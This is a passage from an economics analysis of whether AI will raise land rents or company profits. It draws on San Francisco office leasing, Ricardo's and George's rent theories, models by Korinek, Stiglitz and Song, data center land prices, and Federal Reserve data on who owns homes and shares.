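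The count of AI jobs overstates how many people arrived. CBRE's *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026) explains that it includes existing jobs that employers converted to AI work. The same release shows AI jobs growing by a high percentage in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Dallas, which started with fewer of them. Brookings also sees generative AI spreading to more metro areas. But an earlier Brookings analysis cites work by Nicholas Bloom and others showing that most disruptive technologies of the past 20 years stayed highly concentrated where they began.

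Office leases in San Francisco show the clustering. AI companies occupied 7 million square feet in the city in December 2025, about 12 percent of its occupied office space, according to The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025). They accounted for 58 percent of the space leased in the first quarter of 2026, according to CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they leased 4.4 million square feet, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *San Francisco Office MarketBeat* (2026).

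The gains are very uneven, even between neighborhoods a short walk apart. CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026) gives these figures for the second quarter:

| | Vacancy | Yearly rent per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Bay/China Basin | 17.0% | $111.93 |
| South Financial District | 24.4% | $80.37 |
| Yerba Buena | 62.7% | $66.69 |
| Whole city | 29.2% | $72.96 |

In Mission Bay, where OpenAI expanded, office rents rose 26.5 percent in a year. Across the whole city, office rents were still 17.5 percent below their 2020 peak, and about 26 million square feet stood empty. It looks like a few blocks are going from empty to busy while others stay empty, which is what we would expect if firms go where other firms already are. This evidence is only suggestive, because a signed lease doesn't show how many people come in to work.

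AI companies are also a special case. They compete for a small number of researchers and do the kind of work that Goff expects to stay in cities, so we can't infer from their choices what an insurance company will do. And a city that depends on one industry takes a risk. Heblich compares Bradford and Leeds, two English cities of similar size around 1800. Bradford specialized in worsted wool and boomed, while Leeds kept a wider mix of industries and ended up more productive. English cities whose jobs in 1881 were as diversified as if split evenly among 20 industries had wages about 4 percent higher in 2020 than cities with the equivalent of seven.

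### Self-driving cars

In the standard model of a city, cheaper travel always makes central land less valuable, because living far away costs less. *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density* (Glaeser, 2026) shows that this result depends on people making a fixed number of trips.

Suppose a household at the edge of a city goes downtown 200 times a year, and each trip costs $20 in time and money. A central home would save it $4,000 a year. Now suppose self-driving cars cut the cost of a trip to $10 by letting passengers work or sleep on the way. If the household still makes 200 trips, a central home saves only $2,000. But if it makes 500 trips because they are easier, its travel costs $5,000 a year, and it has more reason to live nearby than before. Central land becomes more valuable when trips rise by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in their cost.

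Commuting can't grow much because people rarely go to work more than once a day, but they can make more trips for dinners, concerts and visits. Glaeser thinks such optional trips make up a growing share of travel. He expects self-driving cars to favor big cities on balance, as long as traffic doesn't get much worse, because people there spend the most time traveling and can share rides most easily.

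Studies that focus on commuting mostly suggest that people would move toward the suburbs. Goff (2025), in *Transportation Technology*, describes a simulation by Hiramatsu in which self-driving cars draw people to suburbs with poor public transportation. Goff also describes research by Wang on large American metro areas in which prices fall less steeply with distance from the center. Duranton, in *Transitioning to Driverless Cars*, also considers sprawl a real possibility. He adds that driverless cars can travel much closer together than cars driven by people, which would greatly increase the capacity of existing roads.

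Homes can also move out of a city's center while jobs move in. After railways made commuting to London easier, the number of people living in the City of London, the old center, fell from over 120,000 in the mid-nineteenth century to about 10,000 in 1921. Its daytime population rose from about 170,000 around 1871 to 380,000, according to Heblich. If self-driving cars had the same effect in San Francisco, downtown office land could gain value while central apartments lost some of their premium.

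Glaeser expects regulation and existing roads and buildings to limit these changes in the United States and Europe, with the largest effects in east Asia and the developing world. For example, Wang finds that most large American cities, including those in the Bay Area, would have more parking than they need, and that converting the excess to housing could ease the shortage. That would depend on cities allowing owners to build homes there.

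## If machines do most work, does land collect the gains?

The arguments so far assume that most people still earn their living by working. If machines did most of the work, a larger share of income would go to the owners of whatever the machines need. Some economists expect most of that income to go to landowners, because companies can build more machines but nobody can make more land. Others expect the owners of machines and company shares to collect nearly all of it for a very long time. The outcome depends on what people buy as automated goods get cheaper, and on how much land automated production uses, which so far is very little.

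### Why Ricardo and George expected rents to rise

The idea that progress enriches landowners is about two centuries old. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the English economist David Ricardo (1817) imagined three grades of farmland that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume) for the same labor and equipment. While there is plenty of the best land, nobody pays rent. Once a growing population needs the middle grade too, a farmer keeps the same amount of grain whether he uses that land for free or pays 10 quarters for the best land, so the owner of the best land can charge 10. When farmers turn to the worst grade, the best land rents for 20 and the middle grade for 10. City land works similarly, since land in City A rents for more than land in City B by exactly the difference in wages.

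Ricardo did not think that every invention raises rent. In another of his examples, farmers put four equal amounts of capital into the same land, and each adds less grain than the one before. Rent is the sum of the gaps between each amount's yield and the yield of the last one. A better manure then adds 25 quarters of grain to every yield. If people still need only 340 quarters, farmers withdraw the last amount of capital, and rent falls because the gaps are now measured from the third amount's higher yield.

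| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yield from each amount of capital | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 125, 115, 105 |
| Total grain | 340 | 345 |
| Rent | 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

Rent halves, and it recovers only when the population has grown enough to need the extra grain.

The American writer Henry George thought that demand would catch up even if the population never grew, because people's wants grow with their means. In *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*, he describes a man who once fried his own bacon and now owns a block-sized town house, several country houses and a stud farm. If the worst land in use yields 20, just enough to cover wages and interest, it pays no rent. An invention that saves a tenth of the labor and capital lets land that used to yield 18 cover the same costs. Farmers spread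 onto it, and rent on all better land rises by 2, while wages stay the same. If inventions went on until nobody needed to work, George wrote, "rent would take everything."

George allowed for exceptions. If there is enough land of quality 19 to employ everyone, farmers don't move to worse land, and workers and investors keep part of the gain. While only a few people can use an invention, for example because of a patent, they keep the profit from it. AI companies whose models rivals cannot match are in that position now. By George's reasoning, the gains would reach landowners only as competition drove those profits down.

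### A model with machines and fixed land

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, reach a conclusion close to George's with a modern model. Machines in it are perfect substitutes for workers, so output *Y* depends on the sum of human labor *H* and machine labor *M*, together with some other input *K*:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

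Employers pay every worker, human or machine, what the last one adds to output. Suppose that is $80,000 a year. One more machine adds $80,000 of output and earns its owner $80,000, so everyone else's combined income doesn't change. But labor is now slightly more plentiful, so wages fall a little, and the owners of *K* gain what the existing workers lose.

The later effect depends on whether investors can add more *K*. If *K* consists of buildings and equipment, investors build more until each worker has as much to work with as before. In the simplest case, wages then return to their old level, even though workers' share of total income falls toward zero. If *K* includes land, it cannot grow as fast as the number of machines. Real wages fall, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the owners of whatever nobody can reproduce "absorb all the rents."

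Suppose 100 people work on a fixed amount of land, and output grows by about 0.8 percent for each 1 percent increase in workers, human or machine. Firms add machines until the next one would produce less than it costs.

| | No machines | A machine costs $40,000 a year | A machine costs $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 3,100 | 102,300 |
| Output | $10 million | $160 million | $2,560 million |
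| Human wage | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Total human wages | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Cost of machines | 0 | $124 million | $2,046 million |
| Land rent | $2 million | $32 million | $512 million |

Nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so the wage falls to that cost. The payments for machines only cover their cost, including a normal return for the investors who financed them. Of the $36 million that remains in the middle column, landowners get $32 million, or 89 percent, up from 20 percent before there were any machines.

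Land's share of total output stays at a fifth in the example because machines can replace land fairly easily. If they could not, the share would grow. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that inventors would then have more reason to look for ways to save land, such as Ricardo's manure, than ways to save labor. In their model, all technological progress eventually saves land, and economic growth depends on the pace of that progress.

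Wages can also rise while machines take over more of the work. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, more automation raises wages as long as labor's share of output is above a threshold that depends on capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above that threshold in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and that the decline in labor's share accounts for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their model has no fixed land, which keeps wages down in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

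### Rich owners in the center

Land can also make workers worse off through the housing market, even if machines need no land and wages stay the same. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz state that workers lose when land prices rise, even if they produce as much as before. In their paper, they describe a city with its economic activity at the center. Rich people who live off their property take the best central sites, and workers have to find cheaper homes on the outskirts and commute longer.

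Suppose the rich take up so much central land that the city spreads outward and workers at its edge spend an extra hour a day traveling. At the earlier figures of $30 an hour and 230 working days, this costs them $6,900 a year. Workers who live closer in avoid the extra travel, but their rents rise by the same $6,900, because otherwise people at the edge would outbid them. Every worker who rents is therefore $6,900 a year worse off. Workers who own a home near the center break even, because its rental value rises by the same amount.

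This example only works if rich people want to live near the center even when they have no job there. Evidence on remote work shows how much of the premium for central homes can disappear when people no longer have to commute. But some of that premium comes from restaurants, culture and company, which matter to the rich at least as much as to anyone else.

### Does cheaper production raise rents or lower them?

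George assumed that people who can produce more will always use more land. But if they spend the gains on things that need almost no land, such as software or AI services, land rent can fall. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this happens.

People in Song's model buy automated goods, the services of a fixed amount of land, and everything else. Two numbers, β and γ, measure how much they value land and everything else. Their tastes are such that spending on land is always β/γ times spending on everything else. The economy has total resources *M*, apart from the land itself. Producing a quantity *X* of automated goods at a cost of *q* each uses up *qX* of these resources, which leaves *M* − *qX* for everything else. Therefore

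land rent = (β/γ) × (*M* − *qX*).

If β and γ are equal and *M* is 100, land rent is always equal to what remains after producing the automated goods.

| | At first | Spending on automated goods falls | Spending on automated goods rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated goods (*qX*) | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Everything else | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Land rent | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Land rent is added to *M* because landowners receive it as income and spend it again, so total income in the first column is 160.

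Suppose people spend 40 of every 100 on automated goods and the rest on land rent, and automation cuts the cost of each good to a tenth. If people then buy five times as many, spending on them falls to 20 and land rent rises from 60 to 80. If they buy 12.5 times as many, spending on them rises to 50 and rent falls to 50. Rent therefore rises only if the quantity people buy grows by a smaller factor than the cost falls.

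If everyone has the same wealth and tastes, Song shows that the change in rent depends on how quickly people tire of more automated goods. Rent rises if 1 percent more of these goods lowers the value people put on another unit by more than 1 percent, and falls if it lowers that value by less than 1 percent. The table follows Song's simulation, in which productivity grows 100,000-fold.

| Fall in the value of another unit when people have 1% more | Land rent at the start | Land rent at the end |
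|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.8% | 2.8 | 9.9 |

Food probably belongs in the last row, since nobody eats ten times as much when food costs a tenth as much. Computing power may belong in the first row. If AI makes it worthwhile to run a thousand times as many scientific experiments or to produce a film for each viewer, spending on computing could keep growing even as its price falls, which would leave less money to bid for land.

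In this model, high profits at AI companies do not keep rents down. Suppose companies charge 40 for goods that cost 20 to produce. Production uses only 20 of the economy's resources, so land rent is 80, the same as if the companies had charged 20. Their shareholders spend the extra 20, partly on land, so some of the profit goes to landowners, and company shares and land can rise in value together.

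Scarce computing equipment may or may not earn lasting rents. Song simulates two cases. In the first, the stock of chips is fixed, but the chips can do more work as the technology improves. Demand stays the same, and their yearly rent falls from 64 to almost nothing. In the second, there is a hard limit on how much the economy can compute, and the yearly rent rises from 446 to 607. Land works the same way. In Ricardo's example, farmland lost half its rent when each acre could produce more than people needed.

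Song's simulations use invented numbers rather than data, and the formula leaves out several things that matter for cities. It has a single kind of land in fixed supply. If higher rents led to more housing, as they do to some extent in most cities, prices would rise less. Nobody in the model can move, so it doesn't show which city's land would gain. It also keeps total resources *M* constant. If AI doubled both *M* and spending on automated goods, land rent would double from 60 to 120. The formula also assumes that automated goods do not change how much people value land. An AI that makes staying at home more entertaining could reduce what people will pay to live near theaters and friends.

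### The case for machines and company shares

Economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the gains to go mainly to companies. Their essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), notes that a third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands. For the same reason, each additional machine in the past earned less than the one before, while making workers more productive and raising their wages. This kept the share of income going to owners of capital between 20 and 40 percent. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so the owners' share would rise toward 100 percent.

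Trammell and Patel argue that if machines do most work, an ordinary house will be among the worst things to own. It isn't used to produce chips, robots or energy, and it is not a luxury the rich would compete for. Billionaires may bid for the world's most beautiful beach, but not for the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. Bare land is not worth much either. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. Most of the price of a house therefore pays for the building, which wears out, or for being close to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less and less. Company shares should do much better, but their ownership is far more concentrated than the ownership of wealth as a whole.

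Trammell and Patel's comparison with pasture supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. Land made up 39.9 percent of the value of American single-family homes in 2022, according to the FHFA estimate mentioned earlier. That would be about $164,000 for a $411,000 house, while a fifth of an acre of Montana pasture costs $184. Nearly all of the value of a house's site therefore comes from its location. They treat that location value as separate from land, but it is what "land rent" means in the study of city rents. Whether they are right about housing depends on whether people will pay less to be near one another.

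Trammell and Patel may be right about Kansas City but wrong about the center of San Francisco. Many people who recently became rich from AI want to live near one another, and so far their money has gone into the homes that Trammell and Patel's argument would favor. Between 2023 and 2025, home prices rose in the most expensive Bay Area ZIP codes and fell in the cheapest. That fits both Korinek and Stiglitz's example of the rich taking the best sites and the view that ordinary houses gain little. But these buyers still work in the Bay Area, and nobody has yet observed where rich people choose to live when hardly anyone has a job.

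Trammell and Patel's estimate of land's share of income also depends on what counts as land. They estimate that about 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs that this share is growing. In a footnote, they say it would be much higher if it included urban land. They accept that land could become the main source of income in the very long run, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they give no date.

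*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's follow-up essay for the research organization Forethought, gives scarce goods more weight. It lists things that machines cannot multiply, including natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, and uncrowded roads and flight paths. These could take a growing share of spending, though their share is still small. Mining, for example, is 1.2 percent of American GDP. By Trammell's test, which is essentially the same as Song's, spending shifts toward scarce goods if the value of another unit of what machines produce falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles.

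Trammell thinks this will be true of familiar goods. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and perfectly cooked food would rather have one concert ticket than twice as much of everything. But he also lists things people might never tire of, such as extra years of life, research into new products and, for some philanthropists, the creation of happy artificial minds. If people spend ever more on these, most income could still go to machines even though beaches and central apartments stay scarce. On this speculative argument, land would lose out only if people found something that machines can make, that uses little land and that they never have enough of.

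### Would returns to machines keep growing?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but considers a share of nearly 100 percent an extreme case. That would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that investors keep adding capital forever. (The title refers to Thomas Piketty, the French economist whose theory of inequality Trammell and Patel adapt.)

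Investors add a machine only if its earnings cover wear and obsolescence and compensate them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and investors want 3 percent for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. Rapid progress raises the required return, because next year's better chips reduce the value of this year's. If the return on the next machine falls below 33 percent, investors stop adding to the stock. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70 or 80 percent, and workers would still earn something.

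Albrecht says the return on capital could fall, partly because machines need land. In the earlier table, when a machine costs $40,000 a year, firms stop at 3,100 machines because the next one would add less than that on the same land. Landowners would therefore gain more under his argument than under Trammell and Patel's. But he doesn't say when a shortage of land would begin to limit the use of machines, which is the main point on which Trammell and Patel disagree with Korinek and Stiglitz. Albrecht also argues that workers would bear much of a tax on capital, but not of a tax on a fixed factor such as land.

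### Which land do machines need?

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, are the clearest case so far of automated production competing for land. Their developers have paid unusually high prices for it. The table uses figures from Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026) and CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*.

| Site | Sale price | Earlier or usual value |
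|---|---|---|
| 173 acres in Port Washington, Wisconsin | $10.2 million ($59,000 an acre) | $590,000 ($3,400 an acre) |
| 44 acres in Northern Virginia, bought by Amazon | $120 million ($2.7 million an acre) | $39.5 million in 2021 ($0.9 million an acre) |

The Wisconsin family received 17 times the land's fair market value. Developers spent at least $125 million on more than 1,500 acres around Port Washington, where a 672-acre data center is now under construction. In Northern Virginia, data center buyers have pushed land prices beyond what warehouse and factory buyers can afford.

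These sites are valuable mostly because they have access to electricity. Land with power access in key data center markets had become 51 percent more expensive by September 2026, according to CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026), which cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. The firm's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) says that the values of sites with and without power have diverged sharply. *Power Availability Defining Most Coveted Locations in CRE* (Coen, 2026) reports that the Urban Land Institute and the investment firm Heitman expect property markets that produce the most power to do best.

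Ricardo's theory explains the premium well. Suppose one site has a grid connection, and a developer at the next best site would have to spend an extra $2 million per megawatt on a power plant. The owner of the connected site can then charge up to $2 million more per megawatt. But companies can build more grid connections, unlike locations in the middle of San Francisco. When they do, the gap between the two sites shrinks and so does the premium. This could take years, since some transformers now take 68 to 113 weeks to arrive, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*.

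Developers are also moving to places where land and power are easier to get. CRE Daily reports that they have $91 billion of projects under construction in less established markets and another $631 billion planned or committed. Permission to build may be the more lasting limit. *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (Vincent, 2026) describes local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber connections, and reports that only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets is vacant. If local governments allow few new sites, owners of approved land could keep their premium, just as owners of City A's homes gain from its limits on building.

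Even at these prices, land is a small part of what a data center costs. Building one costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, without the chips. Site acquisition accounts for 7 percent of that on average, compared with 21 percent for power infrastructure and 16 percent for contingencies, and land's share would be smaller if the chips were included. If the 7 percent applied to all $2.3 trillion of data center projects under construction or planned in North America, the land would cost about $160 billion. That is less than a quarter of Redfin's $692 billion estimate for homes in the San Francisco metro area.

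Data centers use little land. A 1,200-acre campus planned in Shackelford County, Texas, will supply 1.4 gigawatts of computing and is expected to cost about $25 billion, according to Green Street's *Data Centers*. At the price per acre that the Wisconsin family got, its land would cost $71 million, or 0.3 percent of the expected cost. The main American data center markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, Vincent reports. If they used as much land per gigawatt as the Texas campus, they would cover about 15 square miles, roughly a third the size of the city of San Francisco.

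Data centers might also raise the price of homes nearby. Pascus (2026), in *10 Counties Hold 42% of U.S. Data Centers*, cites a National Association of Realtors study that found home prices rose faster in places with several data centers. This is weak evidence, because developers also choose places that are growing for other reasons, and a finished data center employs few people who would need homes nearby.

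Generating the electricity could take much more land than housing the computers, and this is the use of land that Trammell and Patel have in mind for the distant future. Solar farms need very roughly six acres per megawatt of peak output and produce about a quarter of their peak on average, so running the Texas campus entirely on solar power would take about 34,000 acres, 28 times the area of the campus. At the price of Montana pasture, that land would cost $31 million. Pasture would have to become about 80 times as expensive for the land to cost a tenth as much as the campus.

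## Who owns the land, and who owns the AI companies?

Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gains from automation to go to landowners, while Trammell and Patel expect them to go to shareholders. Past data partly support both views. In the large rich countries, housing accounts for the entire rise in capital's share of income since 1950, but American company profits have also grown since the early 1980s. The richest 1 percent of American households own half of all company shares but less than a seventh of household real estate. Since 2022, shares have gained much more value than AI is likely to have added to land.

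### Housing and capital's share of income

Capital's share is the part of income that goes to the owners of property and companies rather than to workers. Economists measure it before depreciation (gross) or after it (net), and the choice matters for AI. In Albrecht's example, AI hardware earns 33 percent of its value a year and loses 30 percent, so the gross share includes the full 33 percent and the net share includes only 3 percent.

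In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) uses the net share because it measures what owners can spend. He took the national accounts of the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010 and separated housing from everything else. He assumed that self-employed people's income divides between wages and returns on their equipment in the same proportions as companies' income. Housing's part of the net capital share rose from roughly 3 percentage points in 1950 to nearly 10 in 2010. The non-housing part fell steeply in the 1970s and later recovered to about its 1960s level or slightly below. The table shows the three countries with data from the 1950s.

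| Percent of private-sector income, after depreciation | Housing, 1950s | Housing, 2000s | Other capital, 1950s | Other capital, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| France | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 23.4 |

Much of this housing income is never actually paid to anyone, because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. When local rents rise, so does the recorded income of every homeowner in the area. Some of that income is really a return on the owners' work on their homes. Rognlie accepts that his figures may therefore exaggerate the level of capital income from housing, but notes that homeownership has not grown nearly enough to explain a threefold rise.

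Rognlie's explanation is that land became scarcer and building became more expensive, so people had less housing than they would otherwise have had and paid more for each unit. If a shortage cuts the amount of housing by 5 percent and raises net rent per home by 10 percent, owners' total income rises by 4.5 percent. Owners gain only if people don't cut back much when rents rise, which Rognlie thinks most evidence supports. He argues against Piketty's explanation, in which owners' share grows because they save and accumulate more capital. If that were right, the value of capital outside housing would have risen and fallen with its share of income, and it did not.

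Rognlie's housing figures combine buildings and land. Knoll, Schularick and Steger's *No Price Like Home* separates the two by comparing house prices in 14 advanced economies since 1870 with the cost of replacing the buildings. After inflation, house prices were flat from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and then rose strongly. Land accounts for about 80 percent of the rise since the Second World War. Population and incomes grew a great deal during the flat period, so such growth does not always make homes more expensive. Railways and then cars probably helped keep prices flat by opening up new land.

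Research on wealth, rather than income, points the same way. *Land is back, it should be taxed, it can be taxed*, by Bonnet, Chapelle and colleagues, attributes the increase in wealth in the second half of the twentieth century to housing and land. An advocacy wiki page, *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land*, also lists a 2025 panel-data study by Kerspien, Madsen and Strulik that links the fall in labor's share to the kinds of capital an economy has, particularly buildings. Because the study concerns buildings, it is better evidence for the importance of real estate in general than for that of land.

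### Company profits since the 1980s

Barkai (2020), in *Declining labor and capital shares*, divides American companies' output into three parts instead of two: wages, the cost of capital, and pure profit. The cost of capital is the value of buildings and equipment multiplied by the return that investors require. Pure profit is what a company earns beyond what it needs to pay workers and investors.

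Suppose a company produces $100 million of output a year, pays $60 million in wages and uses $200 million of capital. If investors require a return of 12 percent a year, including an allowance for wear on the capital, capital costs $24 million and pure profit is $16 million. If the required return falls to 8 percent and nothing else changes, capital costs $16 million and pure profit is $24 million.

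Barkai found that over 30 years the capital share in this narrow sense fell by 30 percent and the labor share by 10 percent, while the profit share rose by more than 12 percentage points. Barkai's 2018 draft estimated the rise at more than 14 points, worth over $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $15,000 per employee. Shareholders gained less at workers' expense than these figures suggest. If labor's share started at about two thirds of output, a 10 percent fall is 6 or 7 points, and the rest of the rise in profits came from cheaper capital.

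The main weakness of this method is that nobody observes the required return directly. Rognlie, who used a similar equation for American companies, found it so hard to measure that he held it constant in one version. He too found that most of the change in capital's share outside housing came from the gap between companies' prices and their costs. The residual could also include the return on things that statisticians undercount, such as research or a company's private data, which matter a lot in AI.

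Rognlie and Barkai seem to disagree mostly because they start in different years. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, found that the profit share fell from 1946 to the early 1980s and has risen since, but in 2015 it was still lower than just after the war. Data starting in 1950 show a rise in housing and no trend in the rest, while data starting in 1984 show a large rise in profits. Both series end before the AI boom, and if AI companies keep high profits, they would add to the rise since the 1980s.

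### Who owns homes and who owns shares

The Federal Reserve's estimates of who owns American wealth run to 2026. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed combines national totals with its household survey, held every three years, and projects each group's holdings forward from the latest survey. The next table uses the second quarter of 2025, the latest quarter with figures for every group and both assets. These figures predate the release of the 2025 survey, so they are projected from the 2022 survey.

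| Households by wealth | Real estate | Percent of total | Company shares | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $6.6 trillion | 13.5% | $25.7 trillion | 50.3% |
| Next 9% | $15.1 trillion | 30.8% | $18.9 trillion | 36.9% |
| Next 40% | $22.6 trillion | 46.0% | $6.0 trillion | 11.7% |
| Bottom half | $4.8 trillion | 9.7% | $0.6 trillion | 1.1% |

The real estate is mostly homes their owners live in. Rental buildings mainly count as business assets, so the table understates how much housing the rich own. Shares include those of privately held corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as listed ones. The table leaves out shares held through pension plans, which are more evenly spread.

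The top 0.1 percent alone held $12.3 trillion of shares, according to the Federal Reserve, twice as much as the 40 percent of households just above the middle. That middle group's portion of all shares fell from 21.2 percent in 2002 to 11.6 percent in early 2026, according to another Federal Reserve series, while the bottom half still owned 1.1 percent. Homes are more evenly spread by income too. Redfin's *The Top 20% of Earners Hold Nearly 60% of America’s Real Estate* reports that the top 1 percent of earners hold 12.7 percent and the bottom fifth hold 5.1 percent. Many people in the bottom fifth are probably retired homeowners.

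Rising share prices have therefore raised inequality at the very top. The top 1 percent of U.S. households now hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve data going back to 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the main cause of the recent increase was three years of strong stock market gains. The wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

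Wealth is also sharply divided by age. Young adults hold 2 percent of the country's wealth and seniors hold 46 percent, according to Walsh (2026), in *Young Adults Hold a Shrinking Share of the Nation’s Wealth*. Young people have always had less because they have had less time to save, but the gap is growing. Between 2022 and 2025, median wealth after inflation fell 23 percent for households under 35 and rose 37 percent for those aged 75 and older, according to the new Federal Reserve survey cited by Kaufman (2026), in *The Wealth Split Is Now the Housing Split*.

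### Which gaps do higher house prices narrow?

Most homeowners in the middle have a mortgage and few assets besides their home, so a rise in house prices greatly affects their wealth. The next table shows how a 10 percent rise in all house prices, or in all share prices, would affect three invented households.

| | Renter | Middle owner | Rich owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | none | $300,000 | $1 million |
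| Mortgage | none | $200,000 | none |
| Shares | none | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Other savings | $10,000 | $30,000 | none |
| Total wealth | $10,000 | $150,000 | $5 million |
| Gain if house prices rise 10% | 0 | $30,000 (20%) | $100,000 (2%) |
| Gain if share prices rise 10% | 0 | $2,000 (1.3%) | $400,000 (8%) |

At first the rich owner has 33 times as much as the middle owner. The rise in house prices reduces this to 28 times, and the rise in share prices increases it to almost 36 times. But higher house prices also widen the gap between the middle owner and the renter, from 15 times to 18.

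Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2020) describe American wealth inequality since 1949 as a race between the housing market and the stock market. In their account, rising house prices kept the middle class from falling behind the rich for decades, even though its incomes grew slowly. When house prices collapsed after 2007 and share prices recovered, wealth inequality rose faster than at any other time since the war. Mortgages increase owners' percentage losses as well as their gains, and Beren notes that the housing crash almost wiped out the bottom half's wealth.

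The wealth gap between owners and renters is already very large. *Homeowners Are Worth $458,900. Renters Are Worth $10,600* (FitzGerald, 2026) takes its figures from the same new survey. Owning a home doesn't explain all of the difference, because owners are older and earn more, and some renters are rich. Kaufman cites an analysis in which the number of renting households with incomes of at least $1 million more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, but only to about 18,400.

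Higher house prices also favor the old over the young. The owners who gain most are those who downsize or leave the house to their children, and most of them are old. People who have not bought yet need a larger down payment, and lenders limit how much they can borrow. Trannoy argues in *Land, Wealth, Inequality and Taxation* that only an inheritance can make up for these limits. Over time, the wealth gap between owners and renters can therefore pass to their children.

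Rising land values also widen the gap in home prices between expensive and cheap places, because land makes up more of the price where homes are expensive. FHFA's estimates put land at 18 percent of the price in the median county and 51 percent in one of the most expensive counties. If land values rise by 10 percent everywhere, a $300,000 house in the first county gains $5,400 and a $1.5 million house in the second gains $76,500. An AI boom would probably widen the gap more, because it would raise land values mostly in places that are already expensive.

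### A 10 percent rise in land values

How large would the gains be if AI raised the value of all American residential land by 10 percent? The calculation needs four assumptions.

- Household real estate is worth $49.1 trillion, the total of the four groups in the Federal Reserve table.
- Land makes up 39.9 percent of that, FHFA's figure for single-family homes in 2022.
- Land's share is the same for every wealth group.
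- There are 130 million households, and buildings and mortgages do not change in value.

The land is then worth $19.6 trillion, so a 10 percent rise in its value adds $1.96 trillion and raises the average house price by 4 percent. The table shows how this gain is split among wealth groups, and how an equally large rise in the value of company shares would be split.

| Average gain per household | Land | Shares |
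|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $204,000 | $758,000 |
| Next 9% | $52,000 | $62,000 |
| Next 40% | $17,000 | $4,400 |
| Bottom half | $2,900 | $330 |

Megaw (2026), in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*, reports total household wealth of $195.9 trillion in mid-2026. By Beren's percentages, the top 1 percent hold about $64 trillion of this and the bottom half about $4.5 trillion. The rise in land values would increase the bottom half's wealth by about 4 percent and the top 1 percent's by 0.4 percent. An equal rise in share prices would add 0.5 percent to the bottom half's wealth and 1.5 percent to the top 1 percent's.

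The land gain could be larger than $1.96 trillion. Erdmann (2025), in *We Are Not as Wealthy as We Thought We Were*, values all American residential real estate at about $58 trillion and attributes only about half of that to buildings, which would make the gain $2.9 trillion. His total presumably includes the rental housing that the Federal Reserve counts elsewhere. If the richest 10 percent of households owned all of that additional property, they would receive about 53 percent of the land gain instead of 44 percent, which is still less than the 87 percent they would receive of a gain in shares.

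Erdmann doesn't count the land half of the total as wealth. He thinks it measures what owners can charge because cities block construction, so the country gains nothing when it rises. That goes too far for a city where land became valuable because people there produce more, but higher land values do mean higher housing costs for tenants and future buyers. Gains in share prices can also come at other people's expense if companies charge more than their costs, as Barkai's profit figures suggest.

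### How much have AI companies gained?

OpenAI and Anthropic alone have gained about as much value since 2022 as that 10 percent rise in land values would add. Redfin estimated in July that OpenAI was worth $1 trillion and Anthropic $965 billion, up from at most a few tens of billions together in 2022. American households do not own all of this gain directly, because much of it belongs to other companies, funds and foreign investors.

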